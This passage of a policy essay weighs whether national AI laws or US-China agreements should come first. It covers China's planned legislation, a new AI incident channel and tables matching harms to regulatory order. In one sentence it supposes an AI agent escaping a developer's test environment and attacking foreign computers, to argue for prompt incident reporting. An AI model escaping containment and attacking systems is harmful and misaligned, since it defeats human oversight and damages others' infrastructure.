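China, meanwhile, is planning more national rules. Its economic planning agency said on 3 November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (November 2026). This makes it harder to argue that an American law would restrain only American developers. But these plans are not law, and foreign governments cannot yet tell how strictly China would apply any new rules to its best developers.

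The two governments had also begun to talk, after an unpromising start. On 14 September Trump said that the only guardrail the United States needed was a strong and smart president, and a spokesman for China's foreign ministry dismissed the American discussion as "fear-mongering". Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet ten days later. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Xi-Trump AI Deal*, thought a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely but that the two countries could cooperate on the worst dangers.

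The summit in Washington ended without a formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, 2026). China and the US did agree to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said on 10 November that the talks would also cover how to assess advanced models before release and how to keep them under human oversight (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026).

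A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The channel needs no new law, so it is a real example of an agreement coming first. But a government can pass on only the warnings it receives. If an AI agent escaped from an American developer's test environment and began to attack Chinese computers, a useful warning would have to reach Beijing within hours. No federal law written for frontier developers requires the company to tell the federal government. California requires developers to report serious incidents, but to state officials, and usually within 15 days.

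| | Asks of national law | Asks of diplomacy |
|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July | Nothing specific, though some tools would need legal backing | An international effort, with American support, to build the means of slowing down |
| Amodei's proposals, September and November | Risk assessments, audits, evaluators inside companies and limits on speed | Coordination with China on safety, without giving up export controls |
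| China's announcement, November | Faster legislation and safety standards from design to use | Nothing |
| US-China incident channel, September | Nothing so far, though it would work better with a duty on companies to report | Prompt warnings, and talks on testing and human oversight |

### Matching the order to the problem

The order is easiest to decide for local harms. If a bank's software unfairly refuses loans, the bank, its customers and the courts are all in one country, so the government can regulate the software whatever other countries do, and would gain very little by waiting for a treaty. An agreement may be useful later, for instance to help regulators share evidence about a program that banks use in many countries.

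Company safety testing suits the parallel order. A country with a large market can require tests on its own, because companies cannot easily leave that market. But if ten countries each required a different test, they would waste the time of developers and of the few people able to run the tests. Belfield expects developers to want common procedures for this reason. Legislators can therefore create the duty to test while the network of institutes works out the methods, and can write the law so that regulators may adopt those methods without another vote. If the methods are late, the duty should still start on time, using national methods.

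In a race between states, neither side wants to restrain its developers first, and each doubts the other's promises. A law that takes effect only once the other side acts can address the fear of going first, if the two governments have agreed on what triggers it and how to check that. Limits on development can wait for the other side, but duties to report chips and training runs should not wait, because they impose little burden and neither government can prove its own restraint without them.

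For military uses of AI, an international agreement needs to come first, because ordinary AI law often does not apply to them. The EU's AI Act excludes systems made exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports similar exclusions in many other countries. The rules that do apply are often unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell whether a rule exists. One country therefore cannot reassure another just by passing a law.

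Some military promises need no new statute. In November 2024, for example, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Trager and colleagues expected wider arms control for AI to be slow, and hoped that methods tested on civilian AI might later help.

| Problem | Order that suits it best | Part played by national law | Part played by the agreement |
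|---|---|---|---|
| Local harms, such as unfair hiring or lending | National rules first | Gives people rights and regulators the power to act | Helps regulators share evidence later |
| Safety testing by companies | Both in parallel | Requires tests and lets a regulator stop a release | Supplies common methods, so that developers do not repeat the same work |
| A race between states | Conditional national rules, with reporting duties in force from the start | Restrains developers once the other state has acted | Defines the trigger and allows each side to check the other |
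| Military use | Agreement first | Controls arms manufacturers and exports | Sets limits that each government orders its own forces to follow |
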